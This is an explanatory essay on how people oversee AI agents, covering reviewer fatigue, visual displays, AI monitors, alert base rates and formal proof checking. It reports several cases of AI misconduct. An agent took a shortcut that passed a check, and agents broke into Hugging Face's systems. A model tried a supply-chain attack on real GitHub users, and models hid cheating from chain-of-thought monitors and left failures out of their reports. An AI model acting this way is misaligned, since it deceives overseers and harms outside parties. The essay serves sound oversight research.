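Reviewers also have more to watch. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts in the task were best able to check the work, but they also had the most to check, since each of their instructions produced about 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices.

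### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that good oversight of an agent takes sustained attention, independent judgement and knowledge of the work, and that long use of AI weakens all three. People get tired of approving things and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Over time, they also lose skills they no longer practise.

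In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and a person has to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add that AI training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired overseers approve any plan with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will produce more such summaries, which will make it even easier to approve plans without thinking.

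Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. There is good evidence that people tire of approving things. Developers report this fatigue, and the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it. There is also a long line of research on automation bias, and early studies find that people who use coding agents take similar shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

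The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which scalp electrodes measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent, and lower connectivity may only mean that the task was easier. A decline within one session might also disappear after a night's sleep. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, so it cannot separate the effects of overseeing AI from the effects of no longer doing the work themselves.

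A company could test this by randomly assigning some engineers to spend six months mostly reviewing agents' code and others to spend it mostly writing their own. It could then give both groups code with the same planted faults and count how many each group found.

If overseers do lose expertise, they could become much less able to recover when work goes wrong. In Anthropic's study, sessions that ran into trouble still ended in confirmed success 15% of the time with expert users, compared with 4% with novices. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value but did not assign people to tasks, so the difference may not be entirely due to expertise.

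One of the objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people may adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that an agent takes actions, whereas a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to catch up. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent, but doesn't show that they adapt enough.

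The three researchers agree that better explanations and logs would help reviewers, but an explanation is useful only to someone who reads it critically, and a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer. Better software also does not relieve the fatigue of a long shift.

Some people hope that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval relies on the same judgement they think is deteriorating. Their argument is less effective against the more modest hope that agents will make fewer mistakes. If faults fall from 5% of changes to 1%, and reviewers become so complacent that they detect 30% of faults instead of 60%, then 0.7 faulty changes in every 100 get through instead of 2. Complacency removes some of the benefit, but far from all of it.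 But if the agents also produce three times as many changes, 2.1 faulty ones get through for every 100 changes they used to produce, which cancels the benefit.

Few organisations could do this sum without first measuring how many faults their reviewers detect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work. If a reviewer catches 5 of 20, the detection rate is about 25%, and the organisation might give the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest regular practice without AI. They warn that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees, and that reviewers might learn to look for canaries instead of real faults.

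### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Overseers can also choose when to focus their attention. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, compares auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it by setting instructions and limits beforehand. The evidence comes from fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks acceptably.

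In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the results fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they audited the steps as well as the answer.

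Auditing every step takes a long time. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a system of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce two city names. Those messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Overseers can read less if they have something simple to look at. Another of the laboratory's tasks was labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and an overseer can see at a glance whether something has gone badly wrong.

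The same plot can fail to show a subtler error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate, so the plot looks fine. The laboratory's scientists also examined the results only after running the agents, so the example shows what a good warning sign might look like, but not whether someone could act on it in time.

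Live monitoring also fails if nobody recognises what is happening. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first intrusion to 9 July, but the company's monitoring did not raise the alert that exposed the activity until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had discovered with the help of AI that its own systems had been broken into. It announced this on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July. One of its teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

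People start steering an agent when they write its prompt, before there is any work to watch. The biologists disagreed about how much the prompt should tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. The biologists also worried that a detailed prompt would give away the solution they were testing for.

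Someone who just wants the work done would not mind telling the agent the solution, but would have to write it out. An instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut, if anyone had thought of it. Passi and Singh see this as the basic difficulty with steering, because an agent has to guess when it gets too little guidance, but giving it too much removes the benefit of delegating.

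The choice also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. An audit works for an unpublished analysis, but it comes too late for deleted data. Setting a limit on what an agent can do takes the same time however many actions the agent takes, while a full audit takes longer as the work grows. As agents produce more, overseers will probably have to rely more on limits set in advance, and audit samples of the work to find out which limits they forgot to set.

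## Does showing changes more slowly help people see them?

Even when overseers audit only a sample of an agent's work, how much they notice may depend on how the screen presents it. Editing tools usually show an AI's changes all at once. Showing them more slowly might help people see them.

Slowing the display gives an overseer more time to respond only if the agent also slows down, for example by stopping after each edit until someone has looked at it. If only the display slows down, the agent carries on and the overseer falls behind. Suppose an agent writes 4,500 words a minute, as in the earlier example, and the screen scrolls at a readable 238 words a minute. After ten minutes, the overseer has seen what the agent wrote in the first 32 seconds. If the agent deleted a file after one minute, the deletion would not appear on the screen until almost 19 minutes in. A slow display therefore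 suits finished work that is waiting for a decision, such as a draft or a pull request, better than live monitoring.

### Animated edits

*AInimation* (Wu and Masson, 2026) presents animations that turn a user's request into the AI's answer. If someone asks a model to correct a paragraph, the words it deleted fade out against red and the words it added fade in against green. If someone asks for a story about Alice, her name moves from the request to the places where it appears in the story. A full sequence lasts at most about six seconds.

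The study compared the animations with answers that appeared instantly, using 16 participants aged 18 to 26. Both versions were on screen for the same total time. If an animation took five seconds and the finished answer stayed up for another three, the instant answer stayed up for eight. People who watched the animation therefore had less time to look at the finished answer.

In one experiment, participants estimated how many words or objects the AI had removed and how many it had added. Someone who reported three removals and four additions when there were five of each had an error of 2 + 1 = 3. These were the average errors:

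| What the AI did | Instant answer | Animated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a text | 7.75 | 1.88 |
| Made an image containing corrected text | 5.81 | 2.06 |
| Corrected the text in an image | 6.19 | 4.12 |
| Added and removed objects in an image | 1.31 | 0.31 |

Overall, the average error fell by about 60%. (The paper calls this a 153% improvement because it divides by the smaller error.)

It is less clear how much of this came from the slow movement. The movement may have helped by drawing the eye, but the animation also marked the changes in red and green, and Wu and Masson did not test a still page with the same marking. Programmers' comparison software already produces pages like that, and they might work just as well, since the marks stay on the screen. Participants also had only a few seconds to look. A reviewer with plenty of time could find the same changes by comparing the texts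 word by word, so the animation might save that reviewer time without preventing many errors.

Wu and Masson also report that people were 20% better at verifying that the AI had followed an instruction, but this experiment measured only how confident they were. Participants checked whether the model had followed an instruction, such as to change only one sentence, and rated how sure they were. The researchers told them that the AI was imperfect, but every answer was correct. Confidence rose by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. An animation that made people trust every answer more, right or wrong, would have produced the same result. To find out whether people catch more mistakes, the researchers would have to include some wrong answers and see whether confidence in those fell.

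Software also has to work out what to animate. Wu and Masson had GPT-5.4 match parts of each request to parts of the answer. It was always right about words that the answer reused, but only 62% of the animations it produced for alterations fitted their definition. They describe the failures as mostly pointless rather than misleading. The 62% doesn't account for changes that got no animation, which would matter more to an overseer. For plain text, ordinary comparison software can list every added and deleted word exactly.

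Some participants wanted slower animations, but people can also miss a change that is too gradual. To notice a model's drift over 20 releases, people need a faster display, such as its first and latest answers side by side.

### Waiting for an answer

A system can also make people wait before they see an answer, or before they can act on it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. Participants rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 or 20 (about 6.1), although the same model wrote all of them. Their trust in the answers and their use of the chatbot did not change significantly. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five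 described using the time to plan or reread. But Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that slow responses lowered people's trust in predictions from algorithms, though not in those from humans.

The way an answer appears can matter more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two AI models. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, but to save money the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared in full within a fraction of a second. Visitors had voted on 265 texts in both forms. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones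 did not do detectably better.

The gradual text may have been easier to follow, or visitors may have given the model credit for visible effort. Either way, reviewers who approve more answers because the text appears gradually are not necessarily judging better, which would require accepting more good answers or fewer bad ones.

There is some evidence that waiting can help. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm responded more slowly, they followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's.

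*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways to make people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click to see it, or give their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the other three groups combined. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right. Across all questions, those three groups did no better than the people who saw the suggestion immediately.

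The timing of a pause may matter too. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered a question, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not help people who distrusted the AI, who may have had nothing left to work out because they had already given their own answer. For people who trusted the AI highly, a forced 10-second pause with the recommendation in view reduced over-reliance. The two pauses had different purposes, so this was not a direct comparison. Still, waiting seems to help mainly when people have something to do with the time, such as forming their own view or examining the answer.

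Tan and colleagues warn that an unexplained artificial delay can mislead people into thinking the AI is reasoning harder. A designer who wants reviewers to pause should therefore show them the work and say what the pause is for.

### Watching instead of reading

Some decisions about an AI system must be made in seconds or minutes, which leaves little time to read. One proposal is to show overseers pictures instead, because people can take in a whole scene at once and quickly notice anything unusual. *IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people can spot an item of a different colour or shape in as little as a quarter of a second. This helps an overseer find a red dot among hundreds of grey ones, but not work out why it is red.

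One version of the idea colours each token a model writes, with a deeper red for a stronger signal from an internal detector. The detector is usually a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity to recognise something such as deception. People could use this help. In *RogueAI* (2026), players tried to tell which of two AI agents was deceiving them and were right 56.6% of the time, while a classifier that used only answer length, hedging, question marks and ellipses was right 75.6% of the time.

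There does not seem to be a published test of whether people catch more deception when the words are coloured, and related work gives reasons for caution. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews* (2025), eight people saw which words in a review suggested that it was fake, with no explanation. All eight were confused, and they made up reasons that were often inconsistent. The detector may also miss the deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and found that most stayed inactive while models lied. A display coloured by those features would have shown almost nothing. (A probe trained specifically to detect lies might do better.)

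False alarms could be just as troublesome. If an agent writes 100 tokens a second and the detector wrongly colours 1% of them red, there is one false alarm every second, or 20 a second with 20 agents. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms but also leave some real deception unmarked. Even an accurate warning may not be enough. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning.

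In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a different display of a model's internal state. It showed people how a chatbot represented them, including their age, gender and education, as inferred from its internal activity. People liked the display, and it helped them expose biased behaviour. They could also check it against what they knew about themselves, which is not possible with a display of whether a model is being deceptive.

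Another suggestion is to mark an agent's activity with icons, such as a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty. If the model chooses its own icons, they show only what it reports doing. ParallelPilot instead works out each coding agent's status from its logs. A card is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when it needs a person and turns green when it reports that it has finished. Long and colleagues tested the cards, a planning tool and automatic summaries together with 16 developers. Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute than without the tools, and at their busiest ran 3.25 agents at once instead of 2.31. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, and the task did not include reviewing code. The test also can't separate the cards' effect from that of the other tools.

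Designers have proposed showing agents as a swarm of coloured dots so that people can watch many at once. AgentGUI instead draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentGUI* that eight people using it answered questions about agents' work 38% faster than with an ordinary dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. However, the questions were about records of single finished runs, so the experiment did not test whether the office helps people watch a group of agents live.

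Islam and colleagues tested whether people could judge a model from a coloured pattern. The pattern was a grid with a row for each object and a column for each moment of a video, green where a vision model labelled the object as present and red where it did not. The 15 participants rated the models' reliability roughly in line with objective scores, after checking only a small fraction of the cells. They were able to do this because they could watch the video themselves. An overseer of coding agents usually has no such easy way to check whether the model is right.

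The more ambitious proposals would turn a model's internal activity into pictures or video, so that a dog appears when the model represents a dog. Nobody seems to have tested whether such displays help people oversee AI systems.

### What a better display cannot fix

A better display can shorten each check, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks. If reviewing sped up as much as answering questions did with AgentGUI, a reviewer could handle about 1.6 times as much work. At the software company that doubled its output, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, so that speedup would not have been enough. People may also use the time they save to run more agents, as the developers with ParallelPilot did, which creates more work to oversee.

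A display also cannot give people the expertise to judge a change. An animation might make it obvious that an agent raised the maximum dose in a hospital's software from 40 to 400 milligrams, but only someone who knows the drug can tell whether the change is correct.

The hardest problem is a change that the display does not show. If an agent's screen shows no red, the agent may be behaving well or the detector may have missed something. Islam and colleagues partly address this with "spy objects", which the user knows are not in the video. Any green cell in a spy object's row is therefore a mistake by the model. Overseers could similarly plant known faults in an agent's work and check whether the display shows them. This would test the display before anyone relied on it, but only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

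## Can AI monitors and summaries stand in for human attention?

However good the display is, a person still has to watch it. Alternatively, an AI model can monitor the agent by reading everything it does and passing on only what seems to matter. The monitor can work at the agent's speed, at any hour, without tiring, and it can look for patterns across the whole record.

AI monitors and summaries may be the only option for the longest records. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* discusses a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a hacking test in which the model wrote about 100 million tokens of reasoning in a single attempt. At the reading speed in the earlier example, one person would need more than 650 eight-hour days to read it all.

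Chan and colleagues compare AI-assisted oversight to higher-level programming languages. Programmers used to write in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Most now write in languages that are easier for people, and a program called a compiler does the translation. The software still behaves roughly as intended, and hardly anyone reads the compiler's output. Perhaps overseers will one day see no need to read agents' logs either. But a compiler has to follow a written definition of the language, so programmers can establish when it has made a mistake. Nobody has written a comparable definition of what is worth reporting from an agent's log.

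Companies already use AI monitors. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report for Google's model of that name, describes monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) and alert a dedicated response team. Google calls monitoring the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor could catch far more cheating on coding tasks if it read the reasoning as well as the actions and outputs, and that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

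### What a summary discards

Summarising is a form of lossy compression, which makes something smaller by permanently discarding part of it. JPEG does this to photographs, and its designers could decide in advance what to discard because they knew which details the eye tends not to notice. Someone who designs a summary of an agent's work must also decide this in advance, but without knowing what the overseer will need.

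Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests. It could fix the program or delete the failing test. The summary "All tests now pass" would be true in both cases, so a reader could not tell from it which one happened. Instructing the summariser to list deleted tests would show the reader the difference, but someone would have to anticipate the deletion to give that instruction.

People accept the loss because summaries save so much time. An agent that writes 270,000 words in an hour, as in the earlier example, leaves a record that takes 19 hours to read. A 200-word summary, which has one word for every 1,350 in the record, takes less than a minute.

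Agents have the same difficulty with summaries of their own work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job exceeds the limit. Coding agents have often dealt with this by compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each round of compaction could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI has therefore given its coding agent, Codex, a way to keep notes as it works and to search the older text.

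In the AISI test, the model apparently became confused during one of many rounds of compaction. It spent the rest of the attempt trying to carry out a software supply-chain attack on two real users of the code-sharing site GitHub who had nothing to do with the test.

An overseer can also keep the full log and use the summary as a guide to it. The overseer can then recover details the summary left out, but only if they have a reason to look for them, and a summary such as "All tests now pass" doesn't give them one.

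### A thousand alerts, nine of them real

A monitor that only raises alerts is an even more drastic summariser, since it reduces each action to a yes or a no. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions in a week and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

$$\text{real alerts} = 10 \times 0.90 = 9$$

$$\text{false alerts} = 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000$$

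The overseer gets about 1,009 alerts, but only nine of them (about one in 112) are real. Most people expect a much higher proportion from a monitor that is right 90% of the time about harmful actions and 99% of the time about harmless ones. The proportion is low because harmless actions are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the harmful ones.

The monitor still saves a lot of time. If checking an action takes five minutes, one person would need about four working years to check all 100,000, but only ten and a half days to check the alerts. However, almost all of those alerts are false alarms, and people who approve a long run of harmless requests tend to stop looking closely. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the real alerts, the monitor and the reviewer together catch 54% of the harmful actions.

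Even if a monitor's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its alarms will be right when the problem is rarer. About 98% of the alarms from Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor were right in a test where nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. With the same error rates and one harmful action in 10,000, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be right.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor for rare events. In the example, a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of actions correctly, compared with 99.0% for the one that catches nine of the ten harmful actions. A small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows the same problem in a real AI judge. The judge matched 72.2% of a person's safety-risk labels overall, but none of the 11 that indicated a risk. Giving every case the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The pilot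 is weak evidence of how often AI judges fail in general, because one person wrote and labelled all the cases and only exact matches counted.

Few published error rates seem to exist for tools that summarise agents' transcripts. Anthropic reports a figure for a related tool, its automated check for Claude Code, which blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. That is close to the 90% in the example, but the number of alerts depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless actions instead of 1%, the overseer would get 19 alerts, and nine would still be real.

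A second monitor could help reach that rate by rechecking the first one's alerts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 18 alerts, eight of them real. However, two monitors built from similar models may well make the same mistakes. In *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants notice time-sensitive dangers, two AI judges agreed on 96.6% of 986 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On a related set of responses, one person's labels agreed with the recorded labels less closely, with a kappa of 0.53. The two figures come from different samples, and the person may sometimes have been wrong, but agreement between two AI judges doesn't establish that either is right.

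Finding out what a monitor has missed is also hard. In the example, one harmful action remains among the almost 99,000 that the monitor did not flag. If the overseer carefully read 1,000 of these at random, the chance of finding it would be about 1%. Estimating the miss rate for rare faults therefore takes much less effort if the overseer plants known examples.

### Where the information gets lost

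Suppose again that an agent deletes a failing test. The overseer may never find out because the agent did not record the deletion. If the agent did record it, the summariser may have left it out, and if the summary includes it, the overseer may take it for routine tidying. All three stages have to work:

$$\text{share recognised} = \text{recorded} \times \text{reported} \times \text{understood}$$

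If 90% of faults appear in the record, the summariser reports 90% of those, and the overseer recognises 60% of the reported faults, then the overseer recognises about 49% of all faults. A perfect summariser would raise this only to 54%. Most work on AI monitors concerns the summariser, but in this example the overseer misses more faults than the summariser does.

The overseer sees no sign of a problem in any of the three cases. To find out which stage failed, someone has to compare the summary with the log, and the log with what the agent did.

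### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and training can change whether it does. Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* describes an experiment that OpenAI reported in 2025. A model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its reasoning often revealed this in phrases like "Let's hack". When researchers penalised the model for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped revealing it, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

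OpenAI did this deliberately, to see what would happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google where it happened by accident. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on a summary of the reasoning would have reported a great improvement.

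A better summariser would not have helped, because the reasoning no longer contained the information. Google could discover the change only by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. Researchers can make this comparison when they have another way to identify a shortcut, such as examining the finished code. It is much harder when the reasoning is the only evidence of, for example, why a model recommended one supplier over another.

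Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. According to safety report passages quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company also avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This rules out an obvious use for a good monitor, training the model until the alerts stop.

Even a penalty unrelated to misbehaviour can make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* gives the example of a model tracking a series of coin flips while being penalised for writing too much. The model starts to abbreviate, and readers can no longer tell for certain what it is working out. The paper proposes that monitoring becomes harder when a reward conflicts with writing the reasoning out clearly. If so, rewards without that conflict should not have this effect.

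Written reasoning still has value despite these problems. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes how the field has shifted from dismissing it as often unfaithful to treating it as a useful tool worth preserving. The Argon figures support both views, since the reasoning revealed most of what Google wanted to know until a training error made it less informative.

Overseers often read the agent's own report at the end of a job, which is even less complete than its reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents' reports concealed failures. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety document for two OpenAI models, quotes the company's finding that both were more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent might write "the data import works" and omit the most important fact, that it had to skip 4,000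 damaged rows. A separate monitor that read the full log might find those rows.

### Does an AI model know what matters?

Even when the record is complete, a summariser has to choose what to include. A monitor can easily report every deleted file, but an overseer with 20 agents will want to see only the deletions that matter, and picking those out requires judgement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related judgement, whether AI models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a poor one. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other.

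Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion preferred the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly distinguishable from guessing. Newer models have not obviously improved. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a score somewhat below chance may be bad luck.

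Some of the models' mistakes would also matter in a monitor. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though their instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A monitor with the same bias might focus on whether an agent completed its task and give too little attention to a side effect that nobody asked about.

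The comparison with people is less clear than it looks from the figures of 60% and 77%. The researchers had talked to each other before settling on their scores, while the models had no discussion. Before talking, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

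The low agreement among experts is also a problem for summaries. If two experienced researchers often disagree about which of two projects is better, a company can't just write a list of what counts as important and give it to a summariser. Instead, it could copy the test's method by having several people discuss a sample of log entries, then using their labels to judge the summariser.

*TASTE* tests how well models judge research proposals, not how well they summarise. Judging proposals is probably harder than noticing that an agent has copied a password into a public file, so *TASTE* is weaker evidence about that kind of monitoring than about the summaries senior staff would want from a laboratory where agents do most of the research. Those staff would need to know which of 500 experiments had changed the laboratory's conclusions, and current models seem unreliable at questions of that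 kind.

### What the reader makes of it

A summary also influences the person who reads it. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An overseer who reads a summary before the log, or instead of it, is open to this bias. People also take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and an AI model can produce both in a summary that misreports the log.

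A single adjective in a summary can mislead the reader. "Removed three redundant tests" sounds like good housekeeping, but the summariser may have copied "redundant" from the agent's own description without checking it. Linking each line of the summary to the relevant part of the log would let the reader check the word, but would not help with events the summary leaves out.

Overseers could also look at a few raw extracts and write down what they think before they see the summary. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in the experiment with photographs of meals, but they use up some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

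### Checking a proof without following it

An overseer can check some kinds of work without a summary. If someone states that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can confirm it by multiplying, even if they found those factors by luck or with a computer you do not understand.

Mathematical proofs can be checked in a similar way, even when very long. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent running day and night. No person could have followed the search as it happened, but a computer has checked the resulting proof, so people can still rely on the theorem.

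This works because a formal proof leaves nothing to interpretation. The prover writes it in a precise language, such as Lean, in which every step must apply one of a fixed set of rules to earlier steps. A program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, however persuasive the explanation that comes with it. The core of such a checker can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, and they can then use it on any number of proofs. The human effort therefore stays much the same whether a proof has a thousand steps or a hundred million.

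The checker confirms that the proof establishes the theorem's statement, but people still have to read the statement, which is far shorter than the proof, to see whether it is the one they had in mind. OpenAI's theorem, for example, is that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. Someone who wanted to know about fluids with no such force would need a different theorem. People also have to make sure that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption that someone has added.

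The checker also cannot establish how the agents arrived at the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Because the theorem would be true whichever account is correct, people would have to settle this by going through messages, records and dates and judging how reliable they are.

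### Questions with no such check

Most questions overseers have about an AI system resemble the dispute over credit more than the theorem. To prove that a model will not deceive its users, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a program to check each step of the proof. Baig and colleagues point out that detecting deception depends on working out what a model believes and intends, which is itself difficult. They add that much safety research involves forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, so there is nothing to check the forecasts against.

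Users are a further obstacle. A theorem about fluid equations concerns exactly defined mathematical objects, but the safety of medical advice depends on the patient, and nobody has an exact definition of a patient. Research advice is similar. AISI lists it among tasks with no uniquely verifiable solution, and wants better tests for AI systems on such tasks because it expects people to be unable to evaluate the work directly.

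Overseers can sometimes replace a question of this kind with a narrower one that a program can answer. There is no formal check for whether an agent behaved responsibly, but a program can check whether it changed any file outside its own folder by comparing copies of the files from before and after the job, however long the agent's log is. Similarly, engineers can prove that a sorting program always puts its items in order and never loses one. Finding the right narrow questions takes skill, and a system can pass every check while causing harm that none of them covers.

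Measurement is a weaker substitute, but it applies to much more of what AI agents do. If an agent proposes a way to train models faster, a developer can try it and time the result. *TasteVal* (2026) tested judgement about experiments whose results can be measured in this way, and the best model designed them better than the expert baseline. The contrast with *TASTE* suggests that AI can take over more of the judging where results regularly correct its judgements.

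But measuring a result does not check each step the way a proof checker does, so it can miss a shortcut like the one taken by the agent that measured a single fruit fly.

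## Should AI development be slowed to the pace of oversight?

When no program can check an AI system's work, people have to, and slowing AI development would give them more time to do it. In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slowdown, and OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

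### The pace in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, about two months later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply to critics in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its generally available models was therefore about four months behind.

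Outside testers have had weeks or months to work. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models, describes a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a one-month assessment window. Later that year, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Those 11 weeks were longer than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

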